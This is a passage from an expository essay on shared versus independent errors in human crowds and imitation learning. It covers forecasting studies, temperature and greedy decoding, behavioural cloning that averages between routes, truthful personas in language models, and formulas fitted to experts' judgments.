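A few enormous guesses made the ordinary mean too high on every question, by between 59% and more than 1,300%. Lorenz and colleagues got better results from the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and so gives less weight to huge ones, but it was still between 12% and 55% too low. Unlike the errors in the guesses about the ox, these errors tended to be in the same direction, so asking more students would not have removed the bias.

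In the forecasting tournament, pairs of forecasters with the same training were wrong together as often as pairs with different training. Beaumaster and Schrater found a ratio of 1.00, with a confidence interval from 0.996 to 1.006, after allowing for the difficulty of each question and the accuracy of each forecaster. The organisers had assigned forecasters to training at random, so this tests something close to the effect of common teaching, which seems an obvious source of shared error, as with the schoolchildren and their mushroom book.

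That result is precise, but it concerns a particular kind of teaching. Beaumaster and Schrater describe the training as a shared method, and a forecasting method need not teach any particular false belief, whereas a textbook with a wrong fact in it would. Anything that nearly all the forecasters had learned, at school or from the news, would also count in this analysis as part of the question's difficulty. The result therefore does not rule out shared errors from a common education.

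### Copying one another

Beaumaster and Schrater compared 1,894 forecasters in 281 teams, whose members could see each other's forecasts. They found that pairs of teammates were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams in the same year. For groups of three, the figure was 1.21. The teams may not have been formed at random, so people who already thought alike might have ended up together. Even if seeing each other's forecasts caused all of the excess, it is small compared with the multiple of 2.7 for forecasters in general.

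Lorenz and colleagues tested copying in a controlled experiment. Students sat in separate cubicles, in groups of twelve, and answered each of six questions five times in a row. After each round, they saw none of the others' answers for two of the questions, the group's average for another two, and every member's answers for the remaining two. The researchers varied which questions were in which condition. They paid students for answers close to the truth, so agreeing with the group earned nothing in itself.

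When students saw the others' answers, the diversity of their estimates fell sharply, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The truth also lay further from the middle of the estimates. To measure this, Lorenz and colleagues ranked the twelve guesses and counted inward from both ends for as long as the truth stayed between the two guesses reached, which gave a score from 0 to 6. When students saw others' answers, this score fell by about one point, while their confidence rose.

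Diversity fell and the crowd's error hardly changed, so by Page's theorem the individual students must have become more accurate on average. Copying brought the worst guesses closer to the rest but did little to improve the group's central answer. Someone who saw only the final estimates would see twelve confident people in close agreement and could easily mistake that agreement for accuracy.

Copying helps in some settings. Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, had groups of eight people guess over twenty rounds whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls. The majority colour made up 60% of the balls, and each player saw one ball drawn from the urn each round. In one version, players saw everybody's draws. In another, they also saw everybody's past guesses, which added no information about the urn, yet they guessed right more often. They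 relied on the others mainly when the draws were close to even, so perhaps they used other people's guesses to check their own interpretation of the draws.

That experiment measured how often individuals were right, and the individuals in Zurich improved too, so the results conflict less than they first appear to. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduced an earlier experiment with a mathematical model and concluded that the effect of influence depends on how diverse and accurate the group is initially. In Zurich, for example, collective error declined slightly among students who saw the group's average. Most guesses were too low and the average was too high, so moving towards the average also brought most students closer to the truth.

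Discussion can help more than just seeing a number, because people can give reasons. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a 2018 study in which one minute of discussion in small groups produced better combined answers than independent judgments did. More shared error can therefore be acceptable if people become accurate enough to make up for it.

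### Consulting the same AI

People who ask the same AI model for advice are like teammates who all read one colleague's forecast. Switching to another company's model may not help much, because models tend to share errors. Spiro looked for an effect on Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts of events, giving more weight to recent ones. The study used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022.

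For each question, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before 1 November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023. Three AI models forecast the same questions in 2025. The crowd had tended to move towards the models' forecasts (correlation 0.20), but both might have been moving towards the truth as news came in. Once Spiro allowed for the actual outcome, the crowd moved only about 0.2 percentage points towards the models for every 10 points that separated them, which could easily be chance (p = 0.36).

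This is weak evidence that AI advice leaves people independent. With 179 questions, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. The second measurement came about two months after the launch, when forecasters had had little time to change their habits. Spiro also used different models from the one forecasters could have consulted then. Metaculus reports a weighted median, which would hardly change if a minority of people copied an AI. Most importantly, the study tracked the crowd's forecast, not individual forecasts, so it could not measure whether individuals' errors had become more alike.

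Spiro also compared which subjects people and models misjudged. Before ChatGPT's launch, the crowd's average errors in five subject areas closely resembled the models' (correlation 0.87). On technology, both overestimated the chance of events by about 25 percentage points. Spiro suggests that the models had picked up human biases from their training text. If so, the models' advice would mostly confirm errors that people already share. But a correlation across five points is unreliable, and the technology figure comes from 16 questions. After the launch the correlation was −0.28, though chance could explain even that large a change.

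As with copying, advice can make people more accurate whether or not it makes them more alike. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports a study in which an AI assistant improved people's forecasts even when researchers had instructed it to be overconfident. Spiro proposes an experiment that gives AI help to some forecasters at random, which could measure the effects on both accuracy and similarity if it recorded each person's errors. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) recommends collecting human and AI judgments separately and combining them afterwards, which makes use of the AI's judgment without passing its errors on to people.

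## How an imitation learner combines its demonstrators

On some questions people's errors scatter, and on others they concentrate on one wrong answer. How either pattern affects a model's actions depends on the model's loss and on the rule that turns its predictions into actions. The loss measures how poorly the predictions fit the demonstrations, and training minimizes it. Depending on the combination of loss and rule, the model acts like a randomly chosen demonstrator, or it follows a vote or a numerical average of the demonstrators' answers.

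### From the loss to the mixture

Language models, and most other models that choose among separate options, learn by minimising cross-entropy. For each recorded action, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. An action with a predicted probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. If a fraction m(a) of the recorded actions in a situation are action a, and the model gives that action probability q(a), then:

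average loss = −Σ m(a) log q(a)

The loss is lowest when q equals m. For the 1,000 writers whose spellings split 550 to 450, a model with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 has an average loss of 0.688. Raising the first probability to 0.9 increases the average loss to 1.094, because each of the 450 less common spellings now has a loss of 2.30. In general, the extra loss from using q instead of m is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals m and positive otherwise.

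With enough data and a flexible enough model, cross-entropy training therefore produces the mixture distribution, in which every mistake keeps the frequency it had among the demonstrators. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) analyze the consequences in *Transcendence*, assuming unlimited data and a model that can fit any pattern. They also assume that the experts all face the same situations and that each is equally likely to have supplied any recorded action. They call it "transcendence" when the model's average reward, which training doesn't use, is higher than the best expert's.

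Their first proposition is that a model sampled from its unaltered probabilities cannot outperform its best expert. Sampling this way is equivalent to picking an expert at random and letting that expert act, so the model's average reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them. If three chess players find the best move 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, the sampled model finds it 50% of the time. This is why the model of Abreu and colleagues stayed close to 20% accuracy when they sampled from it without altering its probabilities.

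The proposition holds regardless of how many demonstrators there are or how independent their errors are. If 30% of the demonstrated actions in a situation are wrong, a model that samples its actions will be wrong 30% of the time, whether the errors are many different slips or one shared misconception. Under these assumptions, errors can cancel only through the output rule.

### Temperature as a vote

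To apply a temperature T, the computer raises every probability to the power 1/T and then divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1 again:

probability of action a at temperature T = p(a)^(1/T) / Σ p(b)^(1/T)

Sampling at a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures increase the ratios between them. An option that is four times as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable at T = 0.5 and 256 times as probable at T = 0.25. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most probable option approaches 1, so sampling becomes greedy choice, which amounts to a vote among the demonstrators.

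The table shows how often a model picks the correct action in three situations.

| What the demonstrators did | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% correct, six wrong actions with 10% each | 40% | 73% | 98% | 100% |
| 50% shared error, 30% correct, two other errors with 10% each | 30% | 25% | 11% | 0% |
| 35% shared error, 30% correct, 35 slips with 1% each | 30% | 42% | 35% | 0% |

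In the first row, T = 0.5 squares the probabilities, giving 0.16 for the correct action and 0.01 for each of the six wrong ones. The correct share is then 0.16/0.22, or 73%. In the second row, the same calculation gives 0.09/0.36, or 25%, because squaring favors the shared error over the correct action. No temperature raises the correct share in this row noticeably above 30%.

In the third row, a moderate reduction in temperature removes most of the slips and makes the correct action more likely, but a larger reduction puts nearly all the probability on the shared error. Someone who saw an improvement at T = 0.5 and then switched to greedy choice would get a model that is always wrong in this case.

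Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula for temperature, but it has the same limit, and their proofs depend only on that limit. Their second proposition is that greedy choice beats the best expert if and only if every sufficiently low temperature does too. They then give two cases in which greedy choice wins. In one, a single expert usually acts correctly but sometimes picks an action completely at random. Greedy choice leaves out the random actions, so the model outperforms the expert.

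The other case has several specialists, each perfect in one part of the subject and guessing at random elsewhere. Suppose ten specialists divide the subject equally, and every question has ten possible answers. Each specialist correctly answers all the questions in their own tenth and a tenth of the rest, or 19% overall. On any question, the mixture of their answers gives the correct answer a probability of 19% and each wrong answer 9%, so greedy choice, which picks the most probable answer, is always right.

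This depends on the guesses being random. If the nine specialists who don't know an answer each gave 30% of their probability to the same tempting mistake and spread the rest evenly, the mistake would get 27% of the mixture and the correct answer 17%. Greedy choice would always be wrong on that question, even though one of the ten specialists knows the answer perfectly.

This kind of vote also differs from an ordinary ballot because it counts how often people take each action, not only each person's most frequent action. Suppose one player makes a good move 40% of the time, one blunder 50% of the time and a second blunder 10% of the time. Another player does the same with the two blunders swapped. Each player's most frequent move is a blunder, so a ballot on those moves would tie between the two blunders. But when the players' frequencies are averaged, the good move has 40% and each blunder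 has 30%, so greedy choice picks the good move. Zhang and colleagues use a similar pair of experts to illustrate their argument.

In experiments, lower temperatures helped where the theory predicts. Zhang and colleagues had five simulated experts sort data points into ten classes, each using the correct rule plus its own random noise. The model beat the best expert when the experts differed widely and the temperature was low. Lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions. This result is weaker evidence about human error, because a low temperature removes a model's own random mistakes along with those it copied. In the same group's chess experiments, only some of the models outperformed the players they had learned from.

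In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models on mathematics problems with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. In one version of the training data the errors were random, and in the other all the errors for each type of problem came from a single false rule. With greedy decoding, the largest of the four main models solved 52.8% of test problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on consistent ones. Neither figure is high, partly because these models never got multi-step arithmetic right.

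Krestnikov warns against reading the gap as a preference for truth. Suppose half the answers in the training data are correct and the rest are split evenly among N errors. A model that only reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer probability 0.5 and each error 0.5/N. The correct answer is then the most probable one whenever N is at least two, even though the model gives it no more probability than the data did. When there is only one error, the two answers tie.

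### When the output is a number

Developers often train models that predict numbers, such as steering angles or robot movements, with squared error instead of cross-entropy. Such a model predicts one number per situation, and its loss is the squared difference between that number and the demonstrator's action. The average loss for a prediction c is the variance of the demonstrators' actions plus the squared distance between c and their mean, which is the identity behind Page's diversity prediction theorem. The loss is therefore lowest when c is the mean.

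Averaging is ideal for guesses about an ox's weight, because there is one right answer and the errors on either side cancel. But suppose half of the drivers who meet an obstacle steer 30 degrees left and half steer 30 degrees right. Always steering left gives an average squared error of 1,800, because the error is zero for half the drivers and 60 degrees for the other half. Driving straight ahead gives 900, so it is the best prediction by this measure, even though no demonstrator did it and it is the only one of the three actions that ends in a crash. Zhang and colleagues' first proposition guarantees that a model that samples from the mixture of demonstrators does as well as the average demonstrator, but a model that predicts their mean action can do worse than all of them.

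The next table compares the three ways of choosing, with a shared error in which some drivers cut a corner by 20 centimetres.

| What the demonstrators did | Sampling | Most likely action | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% cut the corner, 40% took the right line | 20 cm off, 60% of the time | 20 cm off | 12 cm off |
| 40% cut the corner, 60% took the right line | 20 cm off, 40% of the time | On the right line | 8 cm off |
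| Everyone cut the corner | 20 cm off | 20 cm off | 20 cm off |
| Half passed an obstacle on the left, half on the right | Passes it safely | Passes it safely | Hits it |

An imitation learner that chooses the most likely action copies a shared error in full if most people make it, and otherwise avoids it. Averaging people's actions always keeps part of the error, in proportion to how many people make it. Averaging is safer when a majority is slightly wrong, provided that the actions in between are also acceptable.

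Robots have reproduced the obstacle example. In *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), a robot had to push a block past an obstacle, and the training data had 100 demonstrations, half going left and half right. A model trained with squared error pushed the block straight into the obstacle. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) reports that, in a task with several valid routes, a cloning model called BCAT took an invalid route between them in all 20 trials. Yet on LIBERO, a standard collection of robot tasks, BCAT succeeded 93.6% of the time, while six models that can represent several routes scored between 92.3% and 97.1%. Averaging seems to do serious harm only where demonstrators choose between clearly separate actions, and many tasks offer few such choices.

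When most drivers go straight past a side road and a few turn into it, the mean steering angle leans slightly towards the side road. In real-road tests in *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023), a model that predicted a single angle had a swerve rate of 89% at difficult sections with side roads, compared with 44% for a model that chose among ranges of angles and 33% for one that predicted a mixture. These figures come from only three road sections and three drives per model, and the models that swerved less did not need fewer interventions over the whole route. The paper attributes this to how little of the route required a choice between distinct actions.

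A model that can represent several possible actions can still fail when it acts many times in a row, because it may choose left at one moment and right at the next. In *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on about 10,000 routes from a planning program that could see the whole map. Robots trained by plain cloning with squared error collided in 56% of tests on maps with familiar numbers of obstacles and 80% on unfamiliar maps. Robots trained with two methods that can represent several possible actions collided about as often, in 55% to 81% of tests.

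Peng and colleagues' own method first selects a gap between obstacles, taking its previous selection into account, and then predicts a movement towards that gap. It succeeded in more than 95% of tests on both kinds of map. A network that received the same gaps as extra input, but didn't have to select one, succeeded in 26% of tests on one kind and 11% on the other. The results are consistent with plain cloning averaging between routes and the other methods switching between them, though Peng and colleagues note that they haven't proved this for each collision.

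### Who appears where

So far, every demonstrator has faced the same situations equally often. But in most large collections, people choose what to write about or which games to play. The mixture then weights each demonstrator by g(i|x), the probability that a record of situation x comes from person i. A person who supplies a thousand records of one situation has a thousand times the weight there of someone who supplies one, and may have no weight in other situations.

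A model can therefore beat its best demonstrator without lowering the temperature. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal parts law and cryptography, each scores 60%. If each wrote nine tenths of the text in their own field, a model sampled at temperature 1 would score 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84%. If both wrote equally about each field, it would score 60%, as the first proposition implies. If each wrote nine tenths of the text in the other's field, it would score 36%, worse than either of them.

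For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can do better than both only if:

average of (reward of a − reward of b) × (weight of a − weight of b) > 0

For the model to outperform both experts, the expert who is better in a situation must tend to be the one who appears more often there. The proof compares the model with each expert. The model's advantage over a is the average of b's weight times b's lead over a, and its advantage over b is the same expression with a and b swapped. Both advantages must be positive, and adding them gives this condition.

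The condition is necessary but not sufficient. In the example where both experts write mostly about their own field, the average is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. It would also be 0.48 if one expert were right 90% of the time on everything, the other 30%, and the better one wrote nine tenths of all the text. But a model imitating those two would be right 84% of the time, less than the better expert's 90%. The model can beat the better expert only if specialisation makes each expert better than the other in some situations.

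Abreu and colleagues tested both routes to a better model with their simulated experts. In the first experiment, 100 experts each knew a fifth of the facts. The result depended on greedy choice and on the large number of experts. With only five such experts, a third of the facts would be unknown to all of them, and one expert's random error could easily tie with the correct answer. With 100, about twenty experts know any given fact.

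In the second experiment, each expert knew either 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in some of the 5,000 clusters. A parameter α controlled how closely the experts kept to what they knew. At α = 1, the chance that an expert wrote down a fact equalled that expert's accuracy in the fact's cluster, so experts wrote nothing about clusters they knew nothing about. At α = 0.8, they wrote down a fifth of the facts they encountered in such clusters. With enough experts, the model reached near-perfect accuracy at both levels of knowledge, and accuracy rose with α.

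Abreu and colleagues present this as an answer to shared misconceptions, since a model can learn the correct answer even when most people are wrong, if those who know it write most of the text. Their experiment supports this only in part, because they created the wrong facts by the same kind of substitution as before and did not give the non-experts a common false belief, which would be harder to overcome. If 95% of people hold a misconception and 5% know better, the informed minority must write more than 19 times as much per person on the subject before greedy choice picks the correct answer. Specialists probably do write that much more on some subjects, but everyone contributes text on others, such as the spelling of an ordinary word.

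Votes and weights can only select an answer that some demonstrator already gives. Abreu and colleagues also studied questions that no single expert could answer because they required combining two facts known to different experts. A language model with a billion parameters answered 34% of these correctly, compared with 20% for a method that used simple word associations. More varied phrasing in the training text raised the model's score to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate fact first, it answered over 60% correctly, since each step was then a question that some expert could answer.

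### When the context identifies the demonstrator

The weights can also change in the middle of a text or a game. What a person has already done is part of the situation, and it makes some demonstrators more likely than others to be the one acting. By Bayes' rule, each demonstrator's new weight is proportional to their old weight times the probability that they would have done what the record shows so far. Nobody programs this rule into the model, but following it improves prediction and so lowers the loss.

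Suppose 30% of writers spell a group of difficult words by ear and get each one wrong 80% of the time, while the other 70% get each one wrong 10% of the time. Before any of these words appear in a text, the best prediction is a 31% chance of a misspelling, so greedy choice spells the word correctly. If the text already contains one misspelling from the group, the probability that its writer spells by ear rises to 77%, and the chance that the next word from the group is wrong rises to 64%. Greedy choice then misspells that word, because the prediction now mostly reflects writers who spell by ear.

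In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) demonstrated the effect with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 articles without saying who wrote which. Of the articles it then generated, 31% were consistent with the first kind of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the third. Most of the model's articles therefore kept to one set of beliefs, whereas a vote over the whole encyclopedia would have mixed the two sets within an article.

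A simple classifier could identify the type of author from the model's internal state partway through an article with 98% accuracy. Andreas could also choose the type by setting the model's starting state. When the model started from the average internal state for the first type, it produced that type's statements 89% of the time. A larger language model showed similar behaviour in ordinary prose. Given a story about a bowling ball and a leaf falling in a vacuum, it correctly completed a physicist character's prediction. For a character who had never seen the demonstration, it wrote that the ball would land first, and then explained why this was wrong.

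#### Truthful and untruthful groups

Real text is rarely labelled as the work of a reliable author, but reliable authors may resemble one another in style or in the other things they write. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that language models group authors by such similarities. They tested the language model Alpaca on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false answers. A classifier could predict whether Alpaca's answer would be true from the model's internal state after it read the question but before it answered. The classifier scored about 65%, better than chance but far from reliable.

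They then trained Alpaca further on true answers to four fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, and training on false answers instead lowered it to 10%. Because the training and test questions concerned unrelated facts, the model must have learned many of the true answers in its earlier training, although it usually gave false ones. On this reading, the extra training changed which group of authors the model imitates.

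A simpler explanation is that the model learned to answer "no", which is often right in TruthfulQA. Joshi and colleagues therefore tried a second set of misconceptions. Training on false answers again reduced truthful answers, from 54% to 31%. But training on true answers raised them only to 59%, an increase within the margin of error.

Their experiment with artificial arithmetic gives clearer evidence. Every equation began with the name of an imaginary author, and each operator had a true and a false meaning. Some authors mostly used the true meanings and others mostly the false ones. When the model had never seen an author use a particular operator, it gave true answers if that author was truthful and false answers if not. It did so only when the training data contained a recognisable group of truthful authors. When the main authors were each truthful about different operators, the model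 gave false answers even for the most truthful of the new authors.

Classifiers could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's internal state, whichever author's name came first. So when most demonstrators share an error, the model may still retain the correct answer. It can produce that answer if the context or further training points towards the minority who give it.

#### Flawed code

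Programmers who use AI to complete their code supply the context, including its mistakes. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) took the first lines of correct programs and reversed one operator, for example by changing a plus to a minus. This reduced the share of CodeGen-2B's completions that passed the tests from 54.9% to 3.1%, which was lower than the 9.3% that passed when the model saw only a description of the task.

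The model may have continued in the style of a careless programmer, but a wrong operator also makes the task harder, because the natural continuation no longer works and a correct program has to compensate for the mistake. *Comment Traps* (2025) avoids this problem by putting the faulty code in comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. Two commercial assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, still carried defects from the comments into new code, while randomly inserted code did not have the same effect. The assistants might have copied nearby text without representing anything about its author. Either way, the programmer gets one person's bug instead of what most programmers would have written.

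#### Chess players

Developers of chess programs can narrow the group of demonstrators before training. Maia is a family of chess programs that imitate people, and each version learns from players in one range of ratings, such as 1100 to 1200 or 1900 to 2000. If most players in the lower range make the same mistake, the version trained on their games can make it too, even if stronger players never do.

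A model that learns from many players might recognise a player's strength or habits from the earlier moves in a game. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their chess model represents the players' identities, but the evidence is weak because the plot they base this on marks the model's internal states by the chance of winning, not by player.

If a model's training data or context narrows the group to a single player, the model's most likely move is the one that player makes most often. Greedy choice still removes random slips. But if the player always misplays a particular rook ending, the model will too, even if nearly everyone else in the database gets it right.

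## Why predictable errors are learned and unpredictable ones fade

In the 1960s, long before chess programs such as Maia, researchers imitated factory managers, psychologists and admissions committees by fitting simple formulas to their judgments. The formulas often did better than the people they copied, although the researchers had not used the correct answers to build them.

The formulas did better because part of an expert's error is unrelated to the recorded facts of the case. A learner cannot reproduce an error on a new case if nothing it sees of that case helps predict the error. But if an expert regularly makes a mistake when a certain fact is present, a learner that sees this fact can learn the mistake as it would learn a skill. In imitation learning, "random" therefore means unpredictable from what the learner sees, so the same mistake can be random to one learner and predictable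 to another.

### Formulas that beat the experts they copy

To build one of these formulas, a researcher gives an expert a set of cases, each described by a few numbers called cues, and records the expert's judgment of each case. Linear regression then finds the cue weights that best predict those judgments. The resulting weighted sum always gives the same answer to the same case. This is a very simple form of imitation learning that minimizes squared error and uses no information about the actual outcomes. Armstrong explains in *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2001) that the psychologist Robyn Dawes named the method bootstrapping because it seems to let forecasters lift themselves by their own bootstraps.

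In 1963 Bowman tried the idea on production planning at companies that made ice cream, chocolate, candy and paint. According to Armstrong, formulas fitted to the managers' own decisions would have improved on those decisions in three of the four cases.

*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used judgments that 29 clinical psychologists had made about 861 psychiatric patients, each clearly diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. The psychologists saw only the patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire and rated each patient on a scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg fitted a separate formula to each psychologist's ratings. Average validity, the correlation between ratings and actual diagnoses, was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for their formulas. The gain was small but consistent, with 86% of the formulas having higher validity than the psychologist they were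 fitted to. When Goldberg fitted the formulas on a seventh of the cases and tested them on the rest, 79% had higher validity than their psychologist.

Dawes reported a similar result in 1971 for the committee that admitted psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he compared this study with four others. The table gives the average validities. The formulas in the last two columns use the same cues but take at most the direction of each cue from the judges.

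| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formulas copied from the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings, judged by the Oregon committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
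| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The copied formula beat the judges in every row of the table. Armstrong describes the gain for the Oregon committee as roughly a doubling, which is more than the table shows, but the committee's own figure comes from only 23 students. The formula was a weighted sum, so it could not express the true rule for the ellipses, whose values the experimenters had built by multiplying features together. It still did better than the people, who had practised for days with feedback.

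Armstrong counted eleven published comparisons between formulas and experts' forecasts. The formulas were more accurate in eight, less accurate in one, and tied in two. Camerer concluded in 1981 that the method should improve judgments under "almost any realistic task conditions". *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a working paper, has the largest collection of evidence among these works, with results from 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. Average validity was 0.55 for the judges and an estimated 0.64 for formulas that copy them.

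That estimate is probably somewhat too high, because Karelaia and Hogarth calculated it from published correlations and did not test the formulas on new cases. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* also criticises earlier reviews for not correcting for problems such as measurement error. The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its exact size.

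### What the formula keeps and what it loses

A short calculation shows which errors a formula removes. Split each of an expert's judgments into f, the part that the formula predicts from the cues, and e, the remainder. Linear regression makes the remainder average zero and leaves it uncorrelated with f. If T is the truth, the expert's error is f + e − T. Squaring this and averaging over the cases gives:

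expert's squared error = formula's squared error + variance of e − 2 × covariance of e and T

The formula's squared error, the average of (f − T)², includes every mistake the expert makes in a way the cues predict. If the expert rates every patient two points too high and gives one cue too much weight, the formula's constant term will be two points too high and it will overweight the same cue. Regression cannot separate misjudged weights from sound ones, because both help predict the expert's ratings.

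The formula removes the variance of e, which includes the effects of boredom, fatigue and distraction. But e can also contain knowledge, because the expert may have noticed a meaningful combination of cues that a weighted sum cannot express, or a fact that the file left out. Armstrong repeats the psychologist Paul Meehl's example of a broken leg, which would be obvious to anyone looking at a racehorse but missing from a formula based on its past races. The covariance term measures how much of this knowledge the formula loses. The formula beats the expert when the variance of e is more than twice its covariance with the truth.

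Goldberg expressed the same balance in correlations:

formula's validity − expert's validity = G × Re × (1 − Rs) − C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Rs measures how closely the formula follows the expert, and Re how closely the best possible formula follows the truth. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained, so it is positive when the expert knows something that a weighted sum does not capture. For the average clinician, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46, Rs was 0.77 and C was 0.08. Perfect consistency added about 0.072 to validity and the loss of the expert's extra knowledge removed about 0.046, for a net gain of nearly 0.03.

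Karelaia and Hogarth's averages show the same balance across many tasks. The formula's advantage was 0.11 for novices, 0.05 for people with some training and only 0.01 for experts. The average values of C for these groups were 0.03, 0.09 and 0.17, so what the formula discarded was more useful when the judge was an expert. Some of this contrast may come from the tasks, since many laboratory exercises contained no useful information beyond the weighted sum. The advantage was also larger when outcomes were more predictable and when judges were less consistent, which agrees with Camerer's earlier analysis.

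#### Inherited mistakes

One of the earliest studies of this kind, published by Hughes in 1917, found an error that experts shared. The experts rated 500 ears of corn, at a time when people used such ratings to predict the size of the crop. Armstrong reports that they largely agreed with one another. A formula for the typical expert matched their ratings closely but correlated only weakly with the actual yield. The experts had put too much weight on the length of the ear, so a formula that copied them more exactly would not have predicted the yield any better.

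In a 1984 study by Werner and colleagues, which Armstrong also describes, fifteen psychiatrists made a similar mistake when predicting which of 40 patients would become violent. Their predictions correlated 0.49 with the patients' suspiciousness, but actual assaults correlated −0.03 with it. The suspiciousness ratings would therefore have helped any learner predict the psychiatrists' judgments, but not the violence.

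A wrong rule can do more damage when a formula applies it every time than when people apply it inconsistently. In the one comparison that Armstrong counted as a loss for the formulas, 116 interviewers rated Israeli military conscripts, and researchers later checked for offences such as desertion. The interviewers' ratings had a validity of 0.230, compared with 0.216 for the formulas. The interviewers had given credit for independence, which Armstrong sees no reason to connect with discipline, and the formulas applied that credit without exception. The difference is small and could also reflect knowledge the interviewers had that the formulas missed. Armstrong makes the same point about academic reviewers, who tend to reject surprising findings. Researchers with such findings benefit when reviewers are unreliable, because a reviewer who applied the bias consistently would reject all of them.

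The five studies in the table give a rough idea of how much error the formulas inherited. Equal weights beat the weights copied from the judges in all five. Both kinds of formula are perfectly consistent and use the same cues, so the difference comes entirely from the weights. The gap is large for the Oregon committee, with 0.48 for equal weights and 0.25 for copied ones. Even random weights did about as well as the copied ones overall. Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing which cues matter and in which direction, but poor at combining them. A formula that imitates experts benefits from their choice of cues but also copies their errors in combining them.

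These studies probably understate the inherited error because they measure validity by correlation, which doesn't change when every rating is off by the same amount. If every clinician had rated every patient two points too psychotic, the measured validity of both the clinicians and the formulas would have been the same.

#### Formulas fitted to a group

Goldberg also averaged the 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient. The averaged ratings had a validity of 0.35, better than the typical formula's 0.31. A formula fitted to the averaged ratings had a validity of 0.33, slightly worse than the ratings themselves. Averaging had already removed most of the clinicians' separate inconsistencies, so the formula had little left to remove, and it still lost whatever the group knew that a weighted sum could not express.

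Averaging people's judgments and fitting a formula to them therefore remove much of the same error, and both leave shared mistakes in place. Cronbach and Gleser wrote in 1965, in a passage Goldberg quotes, that if several judges share a misconception about some piece of information, the formula will use that information badly too.

### Random to one learner, predictable to another

The remainder e depends on the learner as well as the expert. Suppose an admissions officer gives high marks more weight on cloudy days. If the training records contain only the applicants' files, the effect of the weather is part of e, and a model of the officer averages over it. If the records also contain the weather, a flexible enough model can learn to give high marks more weight on cloudy days. The officer behaves the same way in both cases, but recording the weather turns what was noise into a predictable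 error.

The form of the model matters too. Dawes discusses a 1976 study by Libby in which 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers judged 74% of the firms correctly, formulas fitted to their judgments got 72% right, and 77% of the officers beat their own formulas. Goldberg then noticed that some of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions. After he rescaled them and refitted the formulas to the same judgments, 72% of the formulas beat the officers they imitated, because the new formulas could capture more of what was right in those judgments.

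Research on image recognition gives a more extreme example of unpredictable error. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, and added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. The networks still identified more than 90% of new digits correctly. With ten digits to choose from, about 10 of the 100 random labels are right by chance, so in every 101 labels the correct digit gets about 11 and each wrong digit gets about 10. With enough images, the networks can learn the correct digit from this small difference.

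The same arithmetic shows that the result is fragile when errors have a pattern. If people tended to mistake a 4 for a 9, and two more of the hundred labels on each 4 were "9" instead of some other wrong digit, "9" would outnumber the correct label 12 to 11. A network would then learn to call a 4 a 9, although nearly all the noise was still random.

Krestnikov also cites a 2017 finding that networks can memorise labels researchers assign entirely at random. This is compatible with Rolnick's result from the same year, because a network that sees the same mislabelled picture many times can store its label, but that label gives it no information about new pictures. A network can therefore reproduce a random slip in the exact case where someone made it, whereas it extends a mistake that follows a rule to cases no demonstrator handled.

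### Krestnikov's experiment with false rules

Krestnikov's experiment with language models is the most direct test of whether the pattern of errors matters, because it keeps the number of errors fixed and changes only how they arise. The training text consisted of 5,000 mathematical problems in multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation, with worked solutions in English. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

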